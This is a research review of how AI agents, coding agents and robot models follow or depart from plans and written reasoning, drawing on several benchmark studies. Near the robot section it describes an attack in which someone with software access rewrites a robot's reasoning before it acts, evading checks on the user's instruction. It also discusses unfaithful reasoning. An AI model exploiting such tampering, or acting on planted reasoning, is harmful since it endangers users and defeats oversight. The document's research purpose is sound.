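Agents followed longer plans in full less often, partly because missing a single step counts as breaking the whole plan. On ALFWorld, Gemma followed 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of those with six or seven. It would have followed about 36% of the longer plans if it had been as reliable at each step as it was in the shorter ones. But on Mind2Web, DeepSeek's rate fell from 39.2% to 31.2%, a slightly smaller drop than the same calculation predicts.

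These percentages are uncertain because the automatic checker and the human annotators agreed only modestly on whether a run had kept to its plan. Agreement between the two annotators also varied by model, from a kappa of 0.42 for Gemma's runs to 0.19 for Qwen's, though there were only 18 Qwen runs. The comparison covered only ALFWorld, so the figures for websites and software bugs were not checked by people.

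### Where the rise from 48% to 92% comes from

Oota and colleagues then built four programs, called executors, that take an agent through different kinds of plan. They call the full system Planning-as-Routing because the model picks a kind of plan and the software routes the task to the matching executor.

- Fixed plan: the agent writes all the steps at the start, and the software presents them in order.
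- Revised plan: after each step, the agent can change the remaining ones.
- Subgoals: the agent splits the task into parts, and splits those further where necessary.
- Several plans: the agent writes up to four competing plans and tries each from a fresh start, and a model picks the best attempt.

They also ran every executor on every task, whatever kind of plan the model would have chosen. This table gives success rates on two of the benchmarks.

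| | ALFWorld, DeepSeek | ALFWorld, Qwen | ALFWorld, Gemma | SWE-bench, DeepSeek | SWE-bench, Qwen | SWE-bench, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan as text only | 48.0% | 54.0% | 15.3% | 36.0% | 22.3% | 12.6% |
| Fixed plan | 55.6% | 55.0% | 51.5% | 37.2% | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Revised plan | 63.3% | 66.2% | 55.0% | 39.5% | 23.9% | 17.0% |
| Subgoals | 84.0% | 71.4% | 60.0% | 44.2% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
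| Several plans | 91.8% | 79.6% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 29.6% | 21.1% |

The headline result, DeepSeek's rise from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld, compares the first row with the last. The executor in the last row protects against wrong plans by using more than one. If one plan sends the agent to an empty fridge for a tomato, another may send it to the countertop.

More attempts alone don't explain the rise. Oota and colleagues ran DeepSeek three times on each task without a plan and had the same kind of judge choose the best attempt. Success rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, and it would have reached only 60.0% even if the judge had always recognised a successful attempt. The variety of the plans probably accounts for some of the remaining gap.

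The fixed-plan row comes closest to enforcement of a single plan. On ALFWorld, it beat a plan given only as text by 8 points for DeepSeek, 1 for Qwen and 36 for Gemma. Gemma's result is the strongest evidence here that taking an agent through one plan helps. Gemma solved only 11.2% of tasks with no plan and 15.3% with a plan as text, so it may have needed software to keep it following the plan.

The fixed-plan executor did better than a plan given as text in nine of the twelve pairs of model and benchmark, equally well in one and worse in two. The largest loss was on WebArena, where DeepSeek fell from 47.2% to 37.2%. The agents wrote new plans for each condition, so differences between the plans may explain part of any gain or loss.

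On ALFWorld, all three models did better when they revised the plan than when they kept it fixed. On SWE-bench, Qwen and Gemma did better with a fixed plan, while DeepSeek did slightly better with revision. One likely reason is that the agents could learn more as they worked in ALFWorld. They don't know where objects are there until they look, so an early plan is partly guesswork. On SWE-bench, they could read the code but not run tests, so they had fewer ways to discover that a plan was failing. Revising a reasonable plan without good evidence may make it worse.

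The full system, in which the model chooses the kind of plan, did better than a plan written as text in ten of the twelve pairs. DeepSeek's score rose from 48.0% to 72.1% on ALFWorld and from 36.0% to 41.5% on SWE-bench. This is good evidence that software built around a plan can help, but some of the runs used several plans, so the results don't isolate the effect of following one.

### How strictly the software enforces the plan

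The executors leave the agent a lot of freedom. In the fixed-plan executor's prompt for ALFWorld and SWE-bench, each step is described as "a HINT, not a rigid script", which the agent should ignore if the task needs something else. An agent sent to an empty cupboard can therefore search elsewhere. The executor constrains the agent more than the reminders Liu and colleagues gave coding agents (discussed in the next section), because the software decides which step the agent sees, but it still allows many of the departures that could rescue a wrong plan.

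The prompts for the subgoal and several-plan executors contain the same clause, but the revised-plan executor's prompt does not. The comparison between fixed and revised plans is therefore confounded, because only the fixed-plan agent is explicitly allowed to ignore a step. Revision might have had a larger advantage on ALFWorld if the fixed-plan executor had to follow every step.

Oota and colleagues did not use their automatic checker on the executors, since the software presents the steps in order by design, but they did measure how many planned steps the agents completed. With fixed plans, DeepSeek completed 87% of its steps on ALFWorld but only 30% on SWE-bench. With subgoals, it completed 16% on SWE-bench, or about 2 of the 14 steps in an average plan. The subgoal executor was still DeepSeek's most successful one on SWE-bench, so finishing the plan was not what helped it fix bugs.

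### Good-looking plans and the choice of a plan

The earlier finding that plan ratings barely predict success also holds across executors. On ALFWorld, the plans that DeepSeek received only as text scored 2.84 out of 3 on average, and it succeeded in 48% of runs. Its sets of competing plans scored lower, at 2.53, but it succeeded in about 91% of runs. Qwen's competing plans scored 1.94, the lowest of its five conditions, yet Qwen succeeded most often with them.

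The model that rated the plans was given the goal, the available tools and the plan, but not what happened afterwards. It could assess whether "take the mug from the countertop" was a clear and sensible step, but not whether the mug was there. Its instructions count unnecessary steps as a flaw, so it may also have marked down competing plans for redundancy, even though that redundancy is useful when nobody knows which plan is right.

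The agents were also poor at choosing which kind of plan a task needed. Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the tasks, keeping the number of times it chose each kind the same. The models' real choices did not do significantly better than the shuffled ones. More reasoning before choosing often lowered success. DeepSeek's success rate with its first choice fell from 72.1% to 65.6% on ALFWorld and from 46.0% to 38.4% on WebArena. Giving it examples of tasks paired with the kind of plan that had worked for them helped more, raising its ALFWorld rate from 65.6% to 81.2%.

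Even a perfect choice of executor for each task might not help much if the agent can start again. For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, a perfect choice among the four executors would have solved 95.3% of tasks. Running the several-plans executor three times solved 97.8%, counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. This works in a simulation that resets after every attempt, but an agent that has already bought the wrong ticket may not be able to undo the purchase.

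## What happens when a coding agent is given a worse plan?

Coding agents usually fix fewer bugs when their plan leaves out a useful step, and some models do worse with the incomplete plan than with no plan. Liu and colleagues found this by giving the same agents several versions of a plan for repairing software. The plans were only advice, so the results apply to agents that are free to ignore a worse plan.

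### The experiment

Each agent was a language model running in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model read, edit and run code. SWE-agent's standard instructions contain the four-phase plan described earlier: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. Liu and colleagues compared eight settings.

| Setting | Plan in the instructions |
|---|---|
| Standard | navigate, reproduce, patch, validate |
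| No plan | only the request to fix the issue |
| No reproduction | navigate, patch, validate |
| No validation | navigate, reproduce, patch |
| Existing tests added | run existing tests, then the standard plan, then existing tests again |
| Summary added | the standard plan, then a summary of the changes |
| Reordered | navigate, patch, reproduce, validate |
| Reminders | the standard plan, repeated every five steps |

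The four models were OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V3, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and Devstral-small, a coding model from Mistral. They attempted 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified as 500 human-checked problems from 12 Python projects and labels it "flawed". All four models are well behind the best current ones. GPT-5 mini ranks 77th in archived SWE-bench Verified results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. It solved 60.8% of the issues.

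The full study has 21,120 runs, ten for each combination of model and issue. Three of the ten use the standard plan, so every other setting apparently had one run. An earlier release of the data, Intelligent-CAT-Lab's *Evaluating Plan Compliance in Autonomous Programming Agents*, contains 16,991 runs, about one per model, issue and setting.

Results varied by chance across the three standard runs. GPT-5 mini got the same result all three times on 401 of the 497 issues, DeepSeek-V3 on 323, Devstral-small on 308 and DeepSeek-R1 on 287. DeepSeek-R1 was thus inconsistent on 42% of the issues, though nothing had changed between runs. To allow for this, Liu and colleagues repeated their comparisons using only the issues on which a model had been consistent.

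### Scoring compliance

Software labels each of the agent's actions with a phase, and the compliance score combines three measures:

- Phase compliance (PPC) is the share of the planned phases that appear at least once.
- Order compliance (POC) looks at when each phase first appears. It is the largest number of phases that appear in the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity (PPF) is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run together. It falls when the agent does something outside the plan.

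The overall score is their geometric mean, PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3).

In one failed run, the agent began by writing and rewriting a reproduction test (steps 1 to 4). It then read the code (steps 5 to 7), first tried to edit it at step 8, and first validated at step 10. The planned phases of navigate, reproduce, patch and validate therefore first appear at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10, respectively. All four phases appear, so PPC is 1. Three of them (reproduce, patch and validate) are in the planned order, so POC is 3/4. If no action fell outside the plan, PPF is 1, and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3), or about 0.91.

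In another failed run, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without testing anything. Its PPC and POC are both 0.5, which gives a score of 0.63. Skipping a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one because it reduces two of the three measures.

The score records whether a phase happened but not how well the agent did it. An agent could write a faulty reproduction test, spend the rest of the run patching and retesting against it, and still score a perfect 1, because repeating a phase carries no penalty.

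The score also compares the agent's actions with its original instructions, so it counts a sensible change of plan as a violation. The grading model in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* can instead give full marks to an agent that needed to replan and then followed its new plan exactly. Liu and colleagues object that grading by a language model is expensive and may be unstable, and their formula avoids both problems.

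### With the standard plan and with none

Given the standard plan, Devstral-small kept the phases in order but took many steps outside the plan. GPT-5 mini also went outside it and often skipped the reproduction phase. Both models frequently ran the project's existing tests, which is useful but lowers the compliance score because the plan doesn't mention it. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often left phases out or changed their order. DeepSeek-R1 complied least of the four.

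All four models solved fewer issues without a plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which still followed much of the same routine. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, especially DeepSeek-R1, which mostly went straight from reading code to patching it.

DeepSeek-R1 therefore gained a lot from a plan it followed badly. Liu and colleagues suggest that the plan kept the model's reasoning focused and stopped the model from settling on a patch too early. So a plan can affect an agent even when the agent's compliance score is low.

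### Is a bad plan worse than no plan?

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad, incomplete plan is worse than no plan. Their results for the two shortened plans support this more strongly for some models than for others.

| Model | No plan | No reproduction | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | small drop | clear drop | large drop |
| Devstral-small | small drop | clear drop | less affected than by losing reproduction |
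| DeepSeek-V3 | substantial drop | drop | slight drop |
| DeepSeek-R1 | substantial drop, larger than DeepSeek-V3's | collapse | collapse |

GPT-5 mini fits the claim best. It relies on validation to find and improve wrong patches, and it tended to submit too early when the plan left validation out.

Devstral-small's results fit the claim when the plan leaves out reproduction. Both it and GPT-5 mini wrote reproduction tests more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only that phase. They seem to have skipped the tests because the plan omitted them. This would explain how a partial plan can be worse than none, since it can stop the model from taking a useful step it would otherwise have taken.

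DeepSeek-V3 is a counterexample. Leaving validation out of the plan made only a slight difference, while removing the whole plan made a substantial one, so this model apparently did better with three quarters of a plan than with none.

DeepSeek-R1's results are weak evidence about the quality of the plans. When the plan left out the useful reproduction phase, the model produced malformed tool calls on 349 issues, about 70% of the benchmark. It wrote the calls as ordinary text instead of in the format SWE-agent required, and repeated errors ended the run. This failure was even more common, affecting 413 issues, when Liu and colleagues only added a summary at the end, which should not have affected the repair. The model seems to have been fragile to changes in its instructions, whether or not they made the plan worse.

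The failures also distort the relationship between compliance and success. Under the standard plan, compliance was higher overall in runs that fixed the bug. The next table gives average compliance under four altered plans, first for successful runs and then for failed ones.

| Setting | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
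| No validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 has large gaps in compliance between successful and failed runs. Early crashes could explain them, since a run that crashes early both fails and misses most of its phases. For the other models, the difference is never more than 0.04, and in three cases the failed runs complied slightly more. Following an altered plan closely was therefore almost unrelated to fixing the bug.

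### Extra steps and a different order

Asking the agents to run existing tests at the start and end made little difference to GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which already did so. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer issues with this extra phase, even though it is good engineering practice. Running the tests early filled the model's context with long output, and it turned to setting up the test environment instead of looking for the bug. The summary had little effect on any model except DeepSeek-R1.

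When the plan put reproducing the bug after patching it, DeepSeek-V3 resolved 196 issues, up from 191. But on the issues where its results had been consistent, its success rate fell from 38.3% to 38%, a difference of about one issue. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did moderately worse. Devstral-small usually ignored the new order and reproduced the bug before patching it. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that agents replace a poor order with one that works better for them, though it could equally be habit.

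The compliance score may be misleading here. Under the study's general labelling rule, a new test counts as reproduction only if the agent writes it before editing the code. An agent that followed the reordered plan would write the test afterwards, so the software would label it as validation. Unless Liu and colleagues changed the rule for this setting, an agent that followed the plan could score at most 0.83, while one that kept the old order could score 0.91.

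A plan can also be tailored to a particular bug. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), an agent attempts an issue, draws a plan from that attempt and uses the plan to guide its next one. This raised the success rate of an agent based on GPT-5 by a relative 7.2%, enough to raise a 65% success rate to about 70%. Some of the gain may come from what the agent learned about the code on its first attempt, rather than from having a plan.

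### When the standard plan was the trap

The standard plan sometimes hindered the models too. Without a plan, GPT-5 mini solved 34 issues that it had failed with one, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. Many of these successes were luck. If we count only issues that a model had failed in all three standard runs, the totals drop to 4 for GPT-5 mini, 16 for Devstral-small, 4 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7 for DeepSeek-R1.

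Liu and colleagues read these cases and found the same pattern in all four models. The agent followed the plan's instruction to write a test that reproduced the bug, which is hard to do, and got the test wrong. It then got stuck in a loop of patching the code, running the faulty test and seeing it fail. With no plan, the same model skipped the test and wrote a correct patch.

A reviewer would see nothing wrong with this plan, which reflects decades of good practice. It failed because the agent couldn't carry out one of the steps and then relied on the result. Whether a plan is right can therefore depend on the agent using it, and a plan that is right for most bugs can still be wrong for a few.

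The successes without a plan may reflect memory rather than skill, because the benchmark's issues are public and a model may have seen the solutions in training. Liu and colleagues raise the possibility that the agent remembered the correct patch and that the plan diverted it into writing a test. On a new bug, with no patch to remember, skipping the test might not have helped.

Luck also still accounts for some of the controlled counts. Suppose a model solves an issue one time in five whatever its instructions. The chance that it fails three standard runs and then succeeds in a single run without a plan is 0.8³ × 0.2, or about 10%. Under the same control, agents using the plan without validation solved 32 issues that they had failed with the standard plan, compared with 31 for agents with no plan. Liu and colleagues attribute those 32 largely to chance, because the agents had validated their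 patches anyway. The cases they read show that the trap exists, but the counts don't establish how common it is.

GPT-5 mini skips reproduction mainly on easy issues, where the cause of the bug may be obvious. If it does so because it judges that a reproduction test isn't worth writing, forcing it to write one every time would risk a faulty test for little gain on these issues. But GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan left out validation, so a developer might sensibly enforce that phase and let the agent decide whether to reproduce the bug.

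### Harder bugs

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on SWE-bench Pro to see whether the patterns depended on familiar issues. Compliance fell by 13% on average. The DeepSeek models in particular kept reading and patching, often without reaching validation.

We can conclude little from the success rates on this benchmark. The models solved almost none of its 266 Python issues, so the comparison used only the 31 that at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This favours the standard plan because it excludes every issue that an agent could solve only with a different plan or no plan.

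### What reminders did, and the plans they left out

Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models, and the benefit remained on the issues with consistent results. Liu and colleagues found that the reminders kept agents from drifting into side tasks, such as exploring unrelated directories.

Yet the compliance score rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The score may be too coarse to show the improvement. Exploring an unrelated directory counts as navigation, just as reading the right file does, so an agent can become much more focused without its score changing. Or the reminders may have helped mainly by repeating the goal rather than the order of the phases. Testing a reminder that contained only the goal would help separate these explanations.

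The study shows that a worse plan can lower success when the agent is free to depart from it. The reminders always repeated the standard plan, so the study did not test whether holding the agent to a worse plan would lower success further.

When given the plan without validation, GPT-5 mini added phases that enforcement could have removed. Its phase fidelity in successful runs was 0.68. Adding one phase to a three-phase plan gives 0.75, so GPT-5 mini typically added more than one. Some of the added phases were validation, which this model badly needs. Repeating the shortened plan every five steps might have made it validate less and so produce fewer fixes. But the reminders might also have kept it focused, as they did with the standard plan, so the net effect could be more fixes or fewer.

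Liu and colleagues recommend training models to follow whatever plan they receive, so that they rely less on memorised routines. Such training would enforce plans more strongly than a reminder does. It would help a model like DeepSeek-V3 follow good steps it tends to skip, but it could also weaken the habits that led GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small to test their work when the plan didn't include testing.

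The plans in this study also came from developers. A plan the agent writes itself would probably suit its habits better and leave out fewer of the steps it relies on, but it could still include a test that the agent can't write correctly.

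## If written reasoning can correct a robot, can it also mislead it?

Yes, if the robot's movements depend on what the text says. Editing a robot's written reasoning can then rescue a task by fixing a mistake or ruin it by adding one. Researchers have found both effects in simulation, though their size varies greatly between robots and tasks. The experiments also show how often a robot completes a task despite wrong reasoning, and forcing the robot to follow its written reasoning could prevent those successes.

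### Correcting a robot through its reasoning

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained an early reasoning VLA to control a robot arm. Before it moves, the model writes a plan, the current step, the direction to move, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects. In one failed attempt, it labelled a hammer as a screwdriver and then reached for the hammer.

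A person could interrupt the robot once per attempt with a comment such as "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the comment, and the robot used the new text for the next five steps. On some of the hardest tasks, success rose from 32% to 80%. Two robots that write no reasoning benefited less from similar corrections given through their instructions.

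The person was always trying to help, so this experiment measured only how much corrections improved the robot's performance. Part of the gain also came from the person's knowledge and timing, since a comment like "release the mushroom now!" tells the robot something it had failed to work out. Zawalski and colleagues warn that a model can write one plan and carry out another, although their robot's reasoning often matched its actions.

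In *RoboThink*, described earlier, the corrections come from another AI model instead of a person. When that model rewrites the instruction, the robot undoes its motion before following the new one. The robot does better, without retraining, when a better model guides it. Presumably it would do worse with a worse guide.

### Swapping the names of objects

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh and colleagues measured how written reasoning can both correct and worsen the same robot's actions. They used DeepThinkVLA, a reasoning VLA that writes a short text before every ten actions. The text describes the scene and the next movement, such as turning the knob on the stove.

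The researchers created errors by swapping the names of objects. Their software searches a text for names from a list of 29, replaces each one with another name from the list, and leaves the other words alone. For example, "Turn on the stove" can become "turn on the cream cheese box". The software can swap names in the instruction and in the robot's reasoning.

The main experiment used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tabletop tasks. All ten use the same scene and objects, so the robot cannot tell from the camera image which task to do. The robot made 600 attempts under each of four conditions.

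| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Correct | 59.3% |

When both the instruction and the reasoning were wrong, the robot had written its reasoning from the wrong instruction. To pair a wrong instruction with correct reasoning, Trinh and colleagues first had the robot reason from the correct instruction and the current camera image. They kept that reasoning, discarded the actions that came with it, and had the robot choose new actions from the image, the wrong instruction and the correct reasoning. Of these inputs, only the reasoning stated the right goal. They repeated this process before every group of ten actions.

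### What correct reasoning repaired

When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, a gain of 47.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31.7 to 63.8). It helped on all ten tasks, but the gains varied widely. Success rose from 3% to 90% at turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10% at putting the wine bottle on the rack.

Trinh and colleagues pre-registered this comparison, writing down the test and their prediction before running the condition with correct reasoning. They expected success to be 5–15 points below that of runs with two correct texts, but the gap was 38.0 points. The size of the gap counts against their hypothesis that the reasoning, not the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on. The gain counts against the opposite view, that the reasoning only restates what the robot can already see.

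Some of the gap may come from how the researchers inserted the text. The inserted reasoning had its opening and closing markers twice, while the robot's own reasoning has them once. In the one situation they checked, reinserting the robot's own text changed its next action only a little, but they did not measure the effect on success. They also never tested a wrong instruction with no reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from supplying correct text and how much from removing wrong text.

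### What wrong reasoning damaged

When the instruction was correct, wrong reasoning lowered success from 97.3% to 76.5%. This result was not pre-registered. Trinh and colleagues had already observed the effect when they wrote their analysis plan, so they report no significance test for it.

Without enforcement, the robot still did what the user asked in 76.5% of attempts under one kind of wrong plan, in which its reasoning named the wrong objects throughout. A method such as SEAL, which compares a robot's movements with the written step, might prevent many of these successes. For example, if the written step is to turn the knob on the cream cheese, the correct movement, turning on the stove, does not match it. The study did not test this, so it is unknown how much enforcement would amplify the effect of a wrong plan.

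The success rates also do not show what the robot did when it failed, so Trinh and colleagues replayed five attempts at turning on the stove with wrong reasoning. In three, the text named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which were in the scene, and the robot still turned on the stove. In the other two, the text named the cream cheese, which was in the scene, and the robot acted on the cream cheese and failed.

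Five attempts at one task can only suggest a pattern, but this one is plausible. A robot can't act on an object that isn't there, so it may fall back on the instruction. If the wrong object is within reach, the robot can use it. Most of the 29 names refer to objects missing from the scene, so more realistic errors might cause a drop of more than 20.8 points.

### Are repair and damage one property?

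Trinh and colleagues argue that the ability to correct a robot through its reasoning and the ability to mislead it are the same property. The robot chooses its actions from the image, the instruction and the reasoning. Editing the reasoning can help or harm only if it changes those actions. The effect then depends on what the text says, not who wrote it, so anyone who can write the text can change what the robot does.

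An attacker would need software access to change the reasoning after the model writes it and before the model chooses actions, but would not need to touch the robot or interfere with its camera. Filters and approval steps that check only the user's instruction would miss the change. The paper does not show that any real robot gives outsiders this access, though attackers have tampered with the stored plans of web agents.

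Written reasoning can both correct and mislead a robot, but the two effects need not be equally large. For example, if a robot used its reasoning only when it fit the camera image, correct reasoning would help more than wrong reasoning would hurt.

The results for individual tasks support this caution. For putting the bowl on top of the cabinet, correct reasoning raised success from 0% to 72% when the instruction was wrong, and wrong reasoning did no damage when the instruction was right. For putting the wine bottle on the rack, correct reasoning raised success by only 10 points, while wrong reasoning lowered it by 38. Across the ten tasks, the correlation between how much correct reasoning helped and how much wrong reasoning hurt is about −0.27. That is too weak to mean much with so few tasks, but it gives no sign that the tasks easiest to repair are also the easiest to damage. One possible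 reason is that some tasks tend to fail whenever the instruction and the reasoning disagree, whichever is right.

The robot did better with a correct instruction and wrong reasoning (76.5%) than with a wrong instruction and correct reasoning (59.3%). This suggests that the instruction mattered more, but the comparison is uneven because the swapped names in the reasoning varied between attempts, while those in the instruction stayed the same for each task within a set of 20 attempts. Trinh and colleagues calculated in advance that ten tasks would give only a 39% chance of detecting the difference they expected, so they did not test for it.

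### Where wrong reasoning did little

Before the main experiment, Trinh and colleagues swapped names in the robot's reasoning on all four LIBERO task sets but left the instruction correct. Success fell by about 8 points on average, and most of the drop came from LIBERO-Goal.

| Task set | What the robot needs language for | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | which of ten goals to pursue | 19.3 points |
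| Spatial | which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 points |
| Long | very little, since almost every scene has only one task | 4.7 points |
| Object | which object to put in the basket | 3.2 points |

(The drop on LIBERO-Goal is 20.8 points in the main experiment because they had rebuilt the software by then.)

Their explanation is that wrong reasoning does the most damage where language alone determines the goal. The small drop on the Object set is surprising, because the robot has to know which object to pick up, and the swap changes exactly that. But each of those tasks has its own scene, so the robot may have learned in training which object goes with which scene. That would protect it only in scenes it had trained on.

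The kind of error matters too. The researchers also shuffled the sentences, reversed direction words, inserted random words, added padding, and had a language model write plausible but wrong reasoning. Swapping object names did the most damage, more even than the language model's deliberately misleading text, so this robot seems to rely particularly on those names. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, by contrast, gibberish affected the robots' movements more than a reversed action did. Anyone trying to mislead or correct a robot would need to know which words that robot relies on.

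### Which text does a robot follow?

In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three other robot models. They paired the reasoning a robot had produced for one task with the instruction for another, and recorded which task the robot completed.

| Model | Form of its reasoning | Success when both match | Did the reasoning's task | Did the instruction's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
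| GraspVLA | a box around the target and a grasp position | 94.20% | 94.20% | 0% |
| InstructVLA | written subtasks | 45.23% | 16.42% | 13.43% |
| MolmoAct | a path and depth information | 50.40% | 12.94% | 16.26% |

GraspVLA followed its reasoning completely. It succeeded as often with a mismatched instruction as with the right one, and it still succeeded in 92.60% of runs when Huang and colleagues hid the instruction. GraspVLA only picks things up, and its reasoning already gives the object's location, so the instruction adds little. This result is therefore weaker evidence about robots that write their plans in words.

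DeepThinkVLA often completes the task despite wrong reasoning, so forcing it to follow that reasoning could make its results much worse. GraspVLA almost never succeeds when its reasoning is wrong, so enforcement can do little further harm.

InstructVLA and MolmoAct did not clearly follow either text. Each completed one task or the other in about 30% of runs, well below its usual success rate. So a robot that does not follow wrong reasoning may not do what the user asked either.

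### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that decides

Foutter and colleagues call a robot's reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the robot actually chooses its actions. Zawalski and colleagues trained a robot to write reasoning, which raised its success rate by 28 percentage points, so the reasoning was functional. But Huang and colleagues point to later work suggesting that such gains come mainly from what a model learns while training on the reasoning. A robot could therefore benefit without using the text to choose its actions.

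Faithful reasoning in this sense is stricter than plan faithfulness, which requires only that the actions carry out the plan. If a self-driving model's reasoning is faithful, changing the decision in it from "keep to the lane" to "turn right" must make the car turn right. In the strictest version, each stage of the reasoning depends only on the stage before it, and the car's path depends only on the final decision. The camera image can then affect the path only through the reasoning.

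GraspVLA comes close to meeting this requirement. DeepThinkVLA violates it each time it turns on the stove while its reasoning describes milk, and the user benefits from the violation. A car that met the strict requirement could not use what it saw to override a wrong decision, at least until it reasoned again, so its safety would depend entirely on whether its reasoning was right.

Foutter and colleagues also want the reasoning to be right. Their critic, Pinocchio, therefore checks the scene description against the camera image, in addition to checking the later links already described. They recognise that passing these checks does not prove the reasoning is faithful, since a model could write consistent reasoning and choose its path in some other way.

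### Training a driving model to match its reasoning

Foutter and colleagues tested whether a driving model's reasoning improved along with its driving. An annotator compared the model's answers to 200 examples before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The model's predicted path often improved even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a related problem in models that answer questions about images. Reinforcement learning made these models more accurate but could make their reasoning less reliable, and inserting incorrect reasoning made them considerably less robust.

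Foutter and colleagues trained Pinocchio on 40,000 driving records. Some contained the driving model's own mistakes, and others contained errors the researchers introduced deliberately, for instance by replacing a scene description with one from another record. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to label each link as consistent or inconsistent. In a check on 100 records, Gemini's labels matched the majority view of four human annotators 87–95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio's outputs matched Gemini's labels about 87% of the time overall.

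They then trained a driving model on about 100,000 scenarios, rewarding it both for predicting a path close to the recorded one and for reasoning that Pinocchio judged consistent. This table shows results on about 20,000 new scenarios from Germany. "Expert comparison" is a version rewarded by a judge that compared its reasoning with an expert's.

| Reward | Path error | All links consistent | Description fits image | Path fits decision | Path fits reason |
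|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path accuracy | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Expert comparison | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Path accuracy and Pinocchio | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Pinocchio produced the most consistent reasoning overall. Compared with a reward for path accuracy alone, it improved both the description of the scene and the match between reasoning and path, and its path error was only about 4% higher. It should therefore reduce the number of wrong plans while making the car follow its plans more closely.

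But 31% of the descriptions still did not fit the image. A car that follows its reasoning more closely may also follow these errors more. The main experiments did not insert wrong reasoning into the trained model, so they don't show how large this effect is. The expert comparison gave more accurate descriptions but a weaker match between reasoning and path, which might be safer when descriptions are often wrong.

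Gemini also scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to produce what Gemini rates as consistent. The tests only compared predicted paths with recorded driving. The car never followed those paths, so the tests could not show how errors build up over time.

The 1.6-fold improvement in responding to rare hazards, described earlier, is based on very few cases. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add dangers such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 road scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard in its reasoning and responded appropriately in 7.6% of the scenes (about five), compared with 4.6% (about three) for the leading driving model.

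In the same test, the trained model's path was an appropriate response to the hazard in 21 scenes (31.8%). In about 16 of them, the reasoning either missed the hazard or did not properly connect it to the response. Stricter enforcement, which would let the car do only what its reasoning supported, might have prevented some of those good responses.

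## Do models recover from mistakes in their own reasoning, and would enforcement stop them?

Language models often reach the right answer after someone plants an error in their written reasoning, but rarely when their reasoning ends in a mistake of their own. Whether enforcement would stop a recovery depends on whether the model writes the correction down. Most of the evidence comes from maths and logic problems, where the model receives no new information while it works.

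### Open and silent recovery

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem about a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. If a model writes 3 + 4 = 6, its next steps give 10 eggs and $20. The model can still reach the right answer, 9 eggs and $18, in two ways.

- Open recovery: the model writes that 3 + 4 is 7, redoes the later steps and answers $18.
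- Silent recovery: the reasoning runs on to $20 with no correction, but the model answers $18.

Enforcement can hold the model to its latest reasoning or to its original reasoning, with different results.

| | No enforcement | Answer must match the latest reasoning | Answer must match the original reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open recovery | $18 | $18 | $20 |
| Silent recovery | $18 | $20 | $20 |

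The same applies to plans. An agent bound to its latest plan can still replan openly, while one bound to its original plan cannot.

### How well models recover from edits

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They took each model's own correct solutions, cut them at five points between 10% and 90% of their length, and edited the text there in seven ways. The same model then continued from the edited text eight times, which produced about 2.9 million chains of thought. They counted a recovery when at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

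Most models recovered from most edits almost every time. Paraphrasing did the most consistent damage, although it was meant to leave the content unchanged. Models also wrote extra text to recover, as this table shows for eight of them on the maths problems.

| Edit | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|
| A correct step from another model | −0.3% to +14% |
| Paraphrase of everything so far | −62% to +238% |
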